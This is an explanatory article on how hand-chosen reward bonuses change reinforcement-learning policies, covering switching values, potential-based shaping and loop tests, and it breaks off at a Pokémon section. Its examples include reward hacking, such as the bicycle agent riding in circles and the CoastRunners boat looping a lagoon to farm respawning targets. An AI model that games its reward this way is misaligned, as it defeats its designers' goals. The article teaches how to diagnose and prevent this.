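# How hand-chosen reward bonuses determine what a reinforcement learner does, and how to test for it

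## How a bonus sets the best policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a physics simulator or a set of mathematics problems. After each action, a reward function, usually a few lines of code written by the designer, returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Reward functions often contain constants picked by hand, such as 100 for reaching a goal, minus 50 for a crash or 1 for a correct answer. Designers tend to choose these constants by trying a value, watching what the agent does and trying another. The constants deserve more care, because their size can determine both which behaviour has the highest total reward and which behaviour a particular training run produces.

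### An exit and five coins

In a small example game, a robot starts in a corner of a walled grid and has 40 steps to find the exit. The shortest route takes 20 steps. If the robot reaches the exit in time, it receives 20 points minus half a point for each step taken. Otherwise it receives nothing. The grid also contains five coins, one in a niche one square off the shortest route and four in a dead-end passage. The designer wants the robot to get out quickly and places no value on the coins.

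The state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, here the robot's square, the coins still on the grid and the clock. An action is a move to a neighbouring square. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the sum of the rewards over one game, or episode. Many systems discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) per step. With γ = 0.95, a point that arrives after 20 steps adds only 0.95²⁰, about 0.36, to the return. The coin game has no discounting (γ = 1) unless stated otherwise.

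When chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes, so we compare policies by their expected return, written J(π) for a policy π. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) uses J to rank policies, with A better than B when J(A) is greater than J(B). A different J generally gives a different ranking, and even a perfect optimiser will choose a bad policy if J ranks that policy highest. This is the reason to keep a goal metric, which measures what the designer wants, separate from the reward used in training. In the coin game, the goal metric is the number of steps to the exit.

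### Why designers pay for something else

The payment at the exit is a sparse reward, which is zero except at a rare event. An untrained robot moves more or less at random. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4²⁰ sequences of 20 moves, about 1.1 trillion, and only one of them traces a given shortest route. Longer routes also reach the exit in time, but nearly all early games will still end with zero reward. Training algorithms compare what followed one action with what followed another, and when both led to zero, the comparison doesn't show which action was better.

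The robot is much more likely to find the near coin by chance. If it can reach the coin in five moves, it will follow a given five-move path there about once in 1,024 random attempts. So the designer adds a small reward, w, for each coin. This is a shaping reward, an extra reward that guides or speeds up learning, and w is its bonus constant. Knox and colleagues point out that designers have a similar motive in driving, where much of a trip's value comes at its end, perhaps many minutes after the decisions that produced it, which makes shaping very tempting.

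They advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and warn that a shaping reward can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent could ever reach, without the designer noticing. The coin example shows how that happens.

### One straight line for each policy

Let J₀(π) be the expected return of a policy without the bonus, its task return. Let N(π) be the expected number of bonus events in an episode under that policy, discounted if the rewards are. With a bonus of w per event, the expected return becomes

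J_w(π) = J₀(π) + w·N(π)

A penalty is a bonus with a negative w. The formula is exact because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. For a fixed policy, neither J₀ nor N depends on w, so on a graph with w on the horizontal axis, each policy is a straight line with slope N and height J₀ at w = 0.

Three routes matter in the coin game. Route A bypasses the coins. Route B goes into the niche and back out, so it is two steps longer than A. Route C includes the niche and also goes to the end of the dead-end passage and back, so it is 16 steps longer than A in total.

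| Route | Steps | Task return J₀ | Coins N | Return at w = 0.5 | Return at w = 1.5 | Return at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 22 | 9 | 1 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11 |
| C | 36 | 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 12 |

At any w, the topmost line represents the best policy, and its height is the best achievable return. A is best when w is below 1, B from 1 to 1.75, and C above 1.75. Changing w within one of these ranges doesn't change the best policy. The best policy changes abruptly at the switching values, 1 and 1.75.

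For any two policies the crossing point is the task return that one gives up divided by the extra events it gains:

w* = (J₀(π₁) − J₀(π₂)) / (N(π₂) − N(π₁))

Route B earns one point less task return than A but collects one more coin, so the best route switches from A to B at w = 1. C earns seven points less than B but collects four more coins, so the best route switches from B to C at w = 7/4. The lines for A and C also cross, at w = 8/5, but B is still the best route there, because it is worth 10.6 and the other two are worth only 10. A crossing is a switching value only if no other line lies above it. This is easy to check by hand for three lines, but larger problems need a search.

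Discounting also changes the switching values. With γ = 0.95 and a coin that the robot reaches on its fifth step, the task return of A falls to 10 × 0.95²⁰ = 3.58, that of B falls to 9 × 0.95²² = 2.91, and the coin's bonus is multiplied by 0.95⁵ = 0.77. B now overtakes A at w = 0.87 instead of 1. Because the robot reaches the coin well before the exit, lowering γ raises the value of the bonus relative to the task reward.

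The same geometry appears in multi-objective decision-making, the study of agents with several rewards. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes policies as lines and the best value as their upper surface, which is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it consists of straight segments and its slope never falls. The survey makes the weights on the objectives add up to 1, whereas the formula above fixes the task's weight at 1 and lets the bonus's weight vary. For a positive bonus, the two differ only by a factor of 1 + w. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value in every state is convex and piecewise linear in the weights. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning under uncertain models, calls weighted sums by far the most popular way to combine objectives.

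Researchers in this field call the switching values corner weights, and their number depends on the task. Mossalam, Assael and colleagues (2016) used two standard test problems in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the two objectives are time and fuel. Only two combinations of time and fuel are ever best, so there is one corner. In the other, a submarine on a 10-by-11 grid loses one point per step and can fetch any of ten treasures, with the richer ones farther away. The quickest route to each treasure is best at some weight, so there are ten segments and nine corners.

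Mossalam and colleagues had to adjust the values of the treasures to bring that about, because a policy can be a sensible compromise and still not be the best one at any weight. In the coin game, the robot could collect four coins for a task return of 3, which gives the line 3 + 4w. At w = 1.75 that comes to 10, against 10.75 for both B and C, and it trails the best policy by more at every other weight. The survey's example is a mining company that can dig at a site rich in one mineral, a site rich in another, or a poorer site that holds both. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it keeps two sets of clients content, but if its yields are low enough, no pair of prices makes it the most profitable. A designer in that position will see only the two extremes, whatever value of the constant they try.

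### What jumps at a switching value

When the coin bonus w rises from just below 1.75 to just above it, the best route lengthens from 22 steps to 36 and its task return falls from 9 to 2. The best achievable training return stays almost exactly 10.75, so someone who watches only the training reward as w increases will see a smooth curve and miss the sudden drop in task return.

Xu (2025) proves a general version of this in *The Policy Cliff*. If no single reward changes by more than some amount, the optimal value of an action changes by at most 1/(1 − γ) times that amount, a factor of 100 when γ = 0.99. No similar bound holds for the optimal policy. To prove this, Xu starts from a state in which two or more actions tie for best and raises the value of one of them by a tiny ε. Xu then uses the Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to its immediate reward and the best value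 available afterwards, to find a reward function that produces exactly the altered values. The new reward function differs from the old one by at most ε(1 + γ) anywhere, but it makes the favoured action the only best one, however small ε is. If the original policy split its choices evenly among m tied actions, a fraction (m − 1)/m of the probability moves to the favoured action, or half for a two-way tie.

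This result depends on a tie between actions. Xu shows that if every state has a single best action, under the current reward function and all nearby ones, the optimal policy varies continuously with the reward. When the list of actions is finite, this means that small changes in the reward do not change the policy at all, as is the case between two switching values. A jump can also be useful. Xu notes that a designer can deliberately break a tie by adding a small bonus for the option that the main reward fails to favour.

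Entropy regularisation can make this change gradual. It adds a term that rewards randomness to the training objective, so the agent spreads its choices over good actions instead of committing to the best one. Xu proves that this makes the policy respond continuously to the reward, but worse options keep some of the probability. Suppose the robot picks only among the three routes, each with probability proportional to e raised to its return. At w = 1.7 it takes A, B and C about 21%, 43% and 35% of the time, and at w = 1.8 about 17%, 37% and 46%. Its average task return at w = 1.7 is 6.7, well below the strictly optimal policy's 9, but at w = 1.8 it falls only to 6.0, while the optimal policy's falls to 2.

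### Scale, and a constant on every step

Multiplying the whole reward function by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. If every reward in the coin game is tripled, including the one for the exit, the three returns also triple and their order stays the same. But tripling only the coin bonus raises w from 0.6 to 1.8, which makes C the best route instead of A. Whether a bonus of 100 is large or small therefore depends on the rest of the reward function.

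This invariance holds for the optimal policy but not necessarily for training. In the regularised example above, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the weight given to randomness. It makes the best route more likely without changing the ranking of the routes.

Adding a constant to the reward of every step can change the best policy when policies can affect how long an episode lasts. The event is then "a step passed" and N is the length of the episode. With no coin bonus, a robot that leaves after T steps has a return of 20 − 0.5T. A bonus of b points per step changes this to 20 + (b − 0.5)T. The shortest route is best when b is below 0.5, and using all 40 steps is best when b is above 0.5. No value of b makes a moderately quick exit the unique optimum.

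### A crash that may never happen in training

Bonuses and penalties often attach to events far rarer than picking up a coin. Suppose a fast driving policy has a task return of 10 and crashes once in 1,000 episodes, while a slow one has a task return of 9 and crashes once in 10,000. With a penalty of P for a crash, their expected returns are 10 − P/1,000 and 9 − P/10,000, so the slow policy is better only when 0.0009·P > 1, which means P must exceed about 1,111. If a designer sets P at 1,000, reasoning that a crash is a hundred times as bad as a good trip is good, the fast policy is still optimal, with an expected return of 9 against 8.9.

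That calculation assumes the crash rates are known, but a learning algorithm has only the episodes it has seen. The chance that 1,000 episodes of the fast policy contain no crash is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In such a run, the fast policy averages 10 points however large P is, because no penalty appears in the data.

More episodes help, but slowly. Let P be 2,000, so that the fast policy is worth 8 and the slow one 8.8. The fast policy almost always returns 10 and very occasionally −1,990, so its returns have a standard deviation of about 63. Even if crashes are the only source of variation, it takes about 27,000 episodes of each policy before the gap of 0.8 is twice its standard error. A larger penalty widens the gap but also increases the noise, and no penalty brings the figure below about 5,400, because the algorithm still has to experience some crashes.

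Bad luck can also make an algorithm settle on the slow policy when the fast one is optimal. At P = 500, the fast policy averages 9.5 and the slow one 8.95. But about one run in ten will have a crash in its first 100 episodes, which brings the average over those episodes down to 5 or lower. An algorithm that abandons the fast policy at that point and never retries it will stay with the slow one.

People who test safety-critical systems know this difficulty well. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) observes that failures in such systems are too rare to count efficiently by running the policy repeatedly, and develops methods that steer the simulation towards failures and then correct for the steering. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) applies this point to training. It argues that any method that relies on plain random sampling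 should fail to give the guarantees that a highly reliable agent needs, and estimates that perhaps 99% of the field's literature at the time relied on such sampling.

Seeing the event may not be enough either. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports experiments in which a human overseer first blocked every catastrophic action an agent tried in a video game. The overseer then stepped back and the agent received large negative rewards for catastrophes instead, but it never stopped causing them. The researchers examined an agent in the game Pong that was still attempting a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. They switched off its learning and removed the randomness from its choices, and concluded from the results that, as training went on, the network was probably forgetting what it had learned about actions it now rarely took. In an ordinary agent that had already mastered the game, the probability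 of a catastrophic action kept shifting between one in a billion and 0.3. These networks were small by present standards, but the mechanism is still worth knowing because an agent that gets better at avoiding an event has fewer recent examples of the penalty for it.

### The optimal policy and the learned policy

The optimal policy is the one with the highest possible return under the reward function as written, while the learned policy is the one a particular algorithm reaches in a particular run. Changing a bonus constant can alter either one, and someone who sees only that the agent's behaviour changed with the constant can't tell which.

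In the coin game, raising w from 1.5 to 2 changes the optimal policy from B to C. Policy A is optimal at both w = 0 and w = 0.5, so raising w from 0 to 0.5 leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it may well change the learned policy. At w = 0 the robot may never find the exit, whereas at 0.5 the reward for the near coin leads it along the right route, close enough to find the exit. Designers hope for this effect when they add a bonus. One family of bonuses, potential-based shaping, guarantees that the optimal policies don't change.

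The two effects can oppose each other. At w = 1.2 the optimal route is B, which is two steps slower than the designer would like. But if a robot trained without the bonus wanders about until the clock runs out, one that takes B is still an improvement. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, builds on earlier work with a similar principle: when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. This is compatible with the warning from Knox and colleagues, because a shaping reward can lower the best performance a learner can reach and still improve what a weak learner achieves. As the learner gets stronger, the harm becomes more likely to outweigh the benefit.

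The same reward function can lead to different learned policies. Mossalam and colleagues tested three versions of their algorithm on the submarine problem with the same objectives. The versions differed in how much of an earlier network they reused in each new round of training. The version that started each round with a new random network ended up farthest from the true optimum, which an exact planner had computed.

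*MiniOpt* (2026), a system that learns to formulate and solve optimisation problems, was trained with different reward constants that kept the same best outcome. Its accuracy reward pays 2 for a correct solution, −1.5 for an incorrect one and −2 for an invalid output. The researchers also tried 2, 0 and −1, and separately 1, −1 and −1. A correct solution earns the most under all three settings, so a model able to solve every problem would have the same optimal policy throughout. With 2, 0 and −1, the final accuracy was nearly identical to the original. The average training reward was noticeably higher, but only because wrong answers were no longer penalised, which is a good reason not to compare training rewards across different constants. Under both alternatives, the model's choices were less varied throughout training, which the researchers interpreted as reduced exploration.

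The cause of other results is less clear. *When Adaptive Rewards Hurt* (2026) covers a scheduler for low-orbit satellites whose reward is a sum of five weighted terms. The researchers raised or lowered one weight at a time by 20% and retrained the scheduler. Increasing the penalty on switching by 20% raised the total data rate by 157 megabits per second in one scenario and by 130 in another, far more than the experts who had tuned the weights expected. Each of these runs lasted 50,000 steps, a tenth of a full run. The heavier penalty may have made a different schedule optimal, or it may have helped the algorithm find one that was already optimal more quickly. The data rates alone are not enough to tell which happened.

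Scoring both learned policies under both reward functions helps show whether changing the bonus moved the optimum or one training run missed a better policy. Suppose the robot takes route B after training at w = 1.5 and route C after training at w = 2. At w = 1.5, B is worth 10.5 and C is worth 9.5. At w = 2, B is worth 11 and C is worth 12. Each policy scores higher under the reward it was trained on, so the optimum has plausibly moved. Suppose instead that the robot wanders aimlessly after training at w = 0 and takes route A after training at w = 0.5. Even with no bonus, A is worth 10 and wandering is worth 0, so the first run missed a better policy.

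## The bicycle agent, and bonuses that cannot change the best policy

The robot in the coin game can collect each coin only once, so even a badly chosen bonus adds a limited amount to its return. Many shaping rewards have no such limit, because the agent can undo the rewarded event and repeat it, as in the classic case of a simulated bicycle.

### Riding in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal 1,000 metres away. Randløv's *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning* describes the balancing task. At each time step, the agent observes the angle of the handlebars, the tilt of the bicycle and how fast both are changing. It then chooses one of nine combinations of a twist of the handlebars and a shift of the centre of mass. The reward is −1 for a fall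 and 0 for every other step. To succeed, the agent has to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, in which it rides 2.8 kilometres.

A penalty for falling carries no information about where the goal is, so Randløv and Alstrøm also rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal, but they did not penalise it for driving away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. At 2.8 metres per second, each lap takes between 45 seconds and just under two minutes. The agent earned rewards on the half of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

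Klassen gives a smaller version of the problem. The bicycle stands in a row of four squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move within the row loses 1 point, the move into the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right within the row. A move right now earns 2 points and a move left still loses 1, so going right and back earns 1 point. With no time limit, an agent that moves back and forth for long enough will collect more than the 100 points at the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for every move to the left, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the shaping.

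### Bonuses with the same total for every policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this repair. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. A natural choice is minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The extra reward for each move is the discounted potential of the state the agent enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this extra reward if and only if it is optimal without it.

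The proof takes one line of algebra. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted total of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the agent's starting state.

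Potential-based shaping gives every policy from a given start the same slope, −Φ(s₀), on the graph of returns against bonus size. The lines are parallel, so there is no switching value, and the designer can multiply Φ by any number without changing the best policy.

Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, so shaping also preserves near-optimal policies. A policy whose return is half a point below the best remains half a point below it after shaping. Shaping also leaves the optimal policy unchanged for the regularised agents of the previous section, which trade return against randomness, because adding the same constant to every policy's return does not alter that trade-off.

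Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a shaping term is not potential-based, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, the best policy with the term added is suboptimal for the original task. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* says that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made". A designer usually has one environment, where a bonus that is not potential-based may be harmless.

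Klassen's row of squares shows the difference. Suppose each move costs 1 point, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each move right with no matching penalty for moving left. A round trip then earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent still does best to go straight to the goal, even though the bonus is not potential-based. If each move costs only 0.4 points, the same bonus makes a round trip worth 0.2, and the agent does best to shuttle back and forth instead. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* make the point more generally, saying that the converse assumes a free choice of transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies in each given task. With the potential-based form, however, the designer can rely on the guarantee without knowing the environment.

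### Adding up the bonus around a loop

The theorem lets a designer test a bonus without a training run, by adding it up around closed loops, sequences of moves that return the agent to its starting state. Without discounting, a potential-based bonus adds up to Φ(s) − Φ(s) = 0 around any loop. Conversely, if every loop adds up to zero and the agent can always get back to where it came from, the bonus is potential-based, because the total along a path depends only on its two ends. The designer can then recover Φ(s) by adding up the bonus along any path from a fixed reference state to s. If a loop has a positive total, the agent can repeat it to collect more bonus, as the boat-race agent in the next section did.

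With discounting, the total around a loop is no longer zero, even for a potential-based term. Let γ = 0.99, let the potential at the start be −10 and let the bicycle ride a circle of 20 steps. If the first step's reward counts in full, the discounted total is

0.99²⁰ × (−10) − (−10) = 1.82

The 1.82 from circling is part of a fixed total, not an extra gain. A bicycle that stands still for 20 steps receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 on each step, and those rewards also have a discounted total of 1.82. The discounted shaping rewards for the whole ride always total 10. After 20 steps of circling or standing still, the agent has received 1.82 of this, and the rewards still to come are worth 10 at that point, or 8.18 when discounted back to the start. A bicycle that rides to a goal with zero potential receives the full 10 by the time it arrives.

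A one-sided bonus, by contrast, gives the agent 0.5 for each step towards the goal and no penalty for other steps. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away. A circle also takes 20 steps, and ten of them earn the bonus.

| Behaviour | Potential-based, first 20 steps | Potential-based, whole ride | One-sided, first 20 steps | One-sided, whole ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still for ever | 1.82 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
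| Circle for ever | 1.82 | 10 | 4.8 | 26.3 |
| Ride to the goal | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |

With the one-sided bonus, circling forever scores higher than riding to the goal unless the reward for reaching the goal is more than about 21 points. Any positive reward is enough to make riding to the goal the better choice if the bonus is potential-based.

The table also shows how to adapt the test to discounting. A loop of T steps, repeated forever, is worth its first-lap total divided by 1 − γᵀ. Under a potential-based term, all loops through the same state must have the same value. Here the circle and standing still are both worth 1.82/0.182 = 10 under the potential-based term. Under the one-sided bonus they are worth 26.3 and 0, so that bonus fails the test. A designer can start with the few loops an agent is most likely to find, such as moving forward and back, circling, waiting, or picking an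 object up and putting it down.

Failing the test does not prove that the loop is optimal. Klassen presents the 1998 bicycle as a real example of a reward that makes circling better than going to the goal, but circling may not have been better. A straight ride earns the one-sided bonus on every step, whereas a circle earns it on only half of them. In the example above, if the goal is 75 or more steps away, riding straight at it beats circling even with no reward at the goal, because rewards after arrival are discounted so heavily. The real agent's goal was about six minutes' ride away, and Randløv's balancing experiments used γ = 0.99 per step. If the goal experiments used a similar discount, the agent would have earned more by riding straight, and its learned policy of circling was not optimal.

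Cook's *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* gives some support for this reading. It mentions an earlier reinforcement learner, probably this one, that needed 1,700 practice rides and still failed to ride in a straight line. If an agent can balance only in a gentle curve, a bonus for heading toward the goal, with no penalty for heading away, rewards it for circling. A matching penalty would have cancelled that reward whether or not circling was optimal.

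### Endings, time limits and moving potentials

The shaping total over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the proof holds only if the first term vanishes or is the same for every policy. That condition can fail when an episode ends, as it does in the coin game. If Φ is w times the number of coins collected so far, then each coin's bonus of w equals the change in Φ, which is the potential-based form with γ = 1. The state includes the clock, so it never repeats and there is no loop to test. Yet the bonus changes the best route once w exceeds 1.

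The problem is that the routes reach the exit with different potentials: 0 for route A, w for route B and 5w for route C. Klassen explains that, without discounting, the final state must also have a potential of zero. To meet this condition, the designer deducts w for each collected coin when the episode ends, whether at the exit or because time has run out. Every route then has a net bonus of zero, but the robot still receives a signal when it reaches the near coin. For tasks that end, the designer therefore needs to run the loop test and also check that the bonus has the same total over every complete episode from the same start.

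Time limits cause a similar problem. Suppose the training program stops the bicycle after 20 steps, before it can reach a more distant goal. An agent that stood still has received 1.82 in shaping rewards. One that finished at a state with potential −5 has received 10 − 0.818 × 5 = 5.9. Neither has earned any task reward, but the second has the higher shaped return. That may help learning, but it changes the objective. The designer can set the potential to zero at the time limit, as for any other ending. If the limit is there only to make training convenient, the algorithm can instead estimate the value of continuing from the last state, so that the cut-off does not count as an ending.

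The bonuses also cancel only if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same potential it received on entering. If the agent receives 5 on entering a state and the designer lowers that state's potential to 3 before it leaves, the agent keeps 2 points. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Devlin and Kudenko (2012), who let the potential depend on the time step within an episode as well as on the state. They proved that, if this condition holds, learning still converges to the optimal policy even if the potential never settles. Their experiments mainly used randomly generated potentials and did not show better performance.

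### Shaping as a first guess

The scale of Φ cannot change the optimal policy, but it can change the policy the agent learns. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how with a short proof.

Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the return that will follow each action in each state. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action it took part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compares a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with Q-values that are higher by Φ(s) in every state s.

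Suppose the first learner's Q-values all start at 0, and the agent moves from a state with potential −10 to one with potential −9, with no task reward and γ = 0.99. The first learner's target is the shaping reward, 0.99 × (−9) + 10 = 1.09, and its old estimate is 0, so its error is 1.09. The second learner's target is 0.99 × (−9) = −8.91 and its old estimate is −10, so its error is also 1.09. Wiewiora proves by induction that the two learners make identical updates as long as they have the same experiences. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The usual rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the actions' Q-values, so the two learners choose actions with identical probabilities. The proof covers Q-learning, and Wiewiora says it extends to Sarsa, the family of algorithms Randløv and Alstrøm used.

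Choosing Φ therefore amounts to choosing the learner's first guess about the value of every state. The ideal guess is the true optimal value, which would leave the learner almost nothing to learn. A guess that is too high encourages exploration by making untried actions look attractive, while one that is too low can make the learner stick to the first thing it tries. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, when the agent has to reach a goal, initial values that are too low can make the time to find it grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, that time grows only polynomially.

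Klassen describes experiments in which Ng and colleagues varied the scale of the potential, which does not change the best policy. An agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one and loses 1 point per step. Each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise goes in a random direction. The first potential was minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. On a 10-by-10 grid, this gives the starting corner a potential of −22.5, a rough estimate of its true value. The second potential was half as large, which would give −11.25 and make the journey look easier than it is. Doubling the first potential instead would give −45, and an agent that had found any route that loses fewer than 45 points would have little reason to look for a better one.

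In a second grid, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps from start to goal. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8 points. It is safe to reward milestones this way as long as the state records which flags the agent has collected and the potential at the goal is zero.

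Adding a constant to the potential can matter as much as rescaling it. If the bicycle agent receives a penalty of 1 for a fall, and the potential is −10 near the start and zero at every ending, a fall near the start brings an immediate reward of −1 + 10 = 9, while staying upright in the same place brings 0.1 per step. The shaping rewards balance out over a complete episode, but an agent whose Q-values start at zero may fall many times before it learns that riding on is better. If the designer adds 10 to every potential except those of the endings, a fall near the start brings −1 and staying upright in the same place brings 0. The agent now receives positive shaping rewards on the way to the goal and a negative one that cancels them on arrival. Both versions have the same optimal policy, but with the second the agent is much less likely to learn to fall over early in training.

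### A running robot

Most early tests of potential-based shaping used small grids or simple machines. In 2023, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, by Jeon, Heim and colleagues, tested it on a simulated two-legged robot with ten controllable leg joints. The baseline reward mainly encouraged following commanded speeds and turns, with small penalties for jerky or strenuous movement and a penalty of 100 for events such as tipping over. The researchers added three shaping terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. One version gave the robot these terms directly at every step, while the other used them as potentials, so the robot received only their changes.

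All three rewards led to similar performance within 1,000 rounds of training. The potential-based version learned slightly faster and finished with a slightly higher baseline return, which Jeon and colleagues call a marginal benefit. Across ten runs with each reward, the variance was 0.946 for the potential-based version, 1.905 for direct shaping and 2.025 for the baseline alone. This is weak evidence that the potential-based version is more consistent. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a twofold difference in variance about 30% of the time if the final returns are normally distributed.

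Jeon and colleagues added one shaping term at a time and varied its weight from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Under direct shaping, large weights made the robot satisfy the shaping term at the expense of the baseline reward. The term for an upright torso was particularly harmful, since running involves leaning and swaying. Potential-based terms gave far more consistent results across the whole range of weights. The robots' average body height was also consistent with this difference. It was 0.596 metres with direct shaping, almost exactly the designer's hand-picked target, and 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping.

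The theorem does not strictly cover these experiments, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term while training the robot with a discount of 0.99. They did this because the discounted form made learning unstable. A robot that holds a perfect posture has a high positive potential Φ, and under the discounted form it receives −0.01Φ at every step, so good posture appears to cost something. The departure from the theorem is small, as some algebra shows:

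Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′)

The bracketed part is a proper potential-based term. The remainder is a direct bonus, but only a hundredth of what direct shaping would give with the same potential, so it is unsurprising that the robot tolerated large changes in the weights.

### A potential taken from the agent's own estimates

A designer who knows little about the task may not be able to choose a good potential. Adamczyk and colleagues propose using the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a constant η (eta), as the potential, and updating it throughout training. The designer then chooses one number instead of a whole function.

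For an agent that stores its values in a table, they prove that this process converges when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential of each state converges to η/(1 + η) times its true optimal value, which is one eleventh of that value when η is 0.1. Within each state, every action's value falls by the same amount, so the best action stays the same. For γ = 0.99, the upper limit on η is about 0.005. In a 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.8, where the limit is 0.11, calculation was fastest with η at about three times the limit, taking roughly 20% fewer steps than without shaping. The proven range seems to be stricter than necessary, at least in small problems.

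Adamczyk and colleagues then added the method to DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates Q-values with a neural network, and trained the resulting agent on 40 Atari games for 10 million steps. They tried η at 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10, with five runs per setting in each game. The median score across games, on a scale where human performance is 100%, rose from about 45% without shaping to about 60%. A value near 2 worked best overall, and performance declined beyond it. Negative values did worse than η = 10.

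With the best non-zero η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 of the 40 games and more than doubled in five, while shaping lowered scores in six. Choosing the best of six settings after seeing the scores favours the shaped agent, so these counts probably overstate the benefit. The overall curve is less subject to this bias, and it shows that the scale of a potential still matters a good deal when the learning algorithm uses a neural network.

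The convergence proof does not cover the best setting, because (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) never exceeds 1, whatever the discount. It is also uncertain whether the potential itself explains the gain. For one simple learning rule, Adamczyk and colleagues show that their method is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing every reward by the same number. At η = 2, this triples the learning rate and cuts rewards to a third. They note that their Atari agents use a different update with more complicated dynamics, so the equivalence is only a rough guide. Even so, tuning the unshaped agent's learning rate as thoroughly as η was tuned would show how much of the improvement comes from shaping.

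## Game agents paid for events along the way

Most designers of game-playing agents pick an event that usually goes with progress, such as hitting a target, winning a battle or opening a door, and assign it a bonus, rather than deriving the bonus from a potential. How such a bonus fails depends largely on whether the agent can earn it more than once. A penalty can fail differently, by teaching the agent to stop exploring.

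### A boat that never finishes

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The agent's reward was the game's score, which comes from hitting targets along the route, not from finishing the race. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, and the researchers had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race.

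The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a wide circle, timing its laps to hit all three just as they came back. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher than human players on average. According to OpenAI, this was also a higher score than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

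An invented example shows why. Suppose the course has 40 targets and takes 100 seconds, a lap of the lagoon takes 6 seconds and hits three targets, and the game stops after 300 seconds. A boat that races to the finish collects 40 targets, while one that circles until the game stops collects 150. A large bonus for finishing would not fully fix this. Without discounting, the agent would do best to circle for 200 seconds, collecting 100 targets, and then spend the last 100 seconds racing to the finish.

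DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy to going in circles. OpenAI's comparison shows that circling beats a normal race, but not that it beats every other policy. Whether or not circling is optimal, a lap of the lagoon earns a positive total bonus, so the bonus fails the loop test. A designer can keep the targets and remove the gain from circling by rewarding each target only once.

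### Milestones in Pokémon Red

If an event earns a bonus only once, an agent cannot raise its return by repeating it. The bonus can still change which policy is best, as it does in the coin game.

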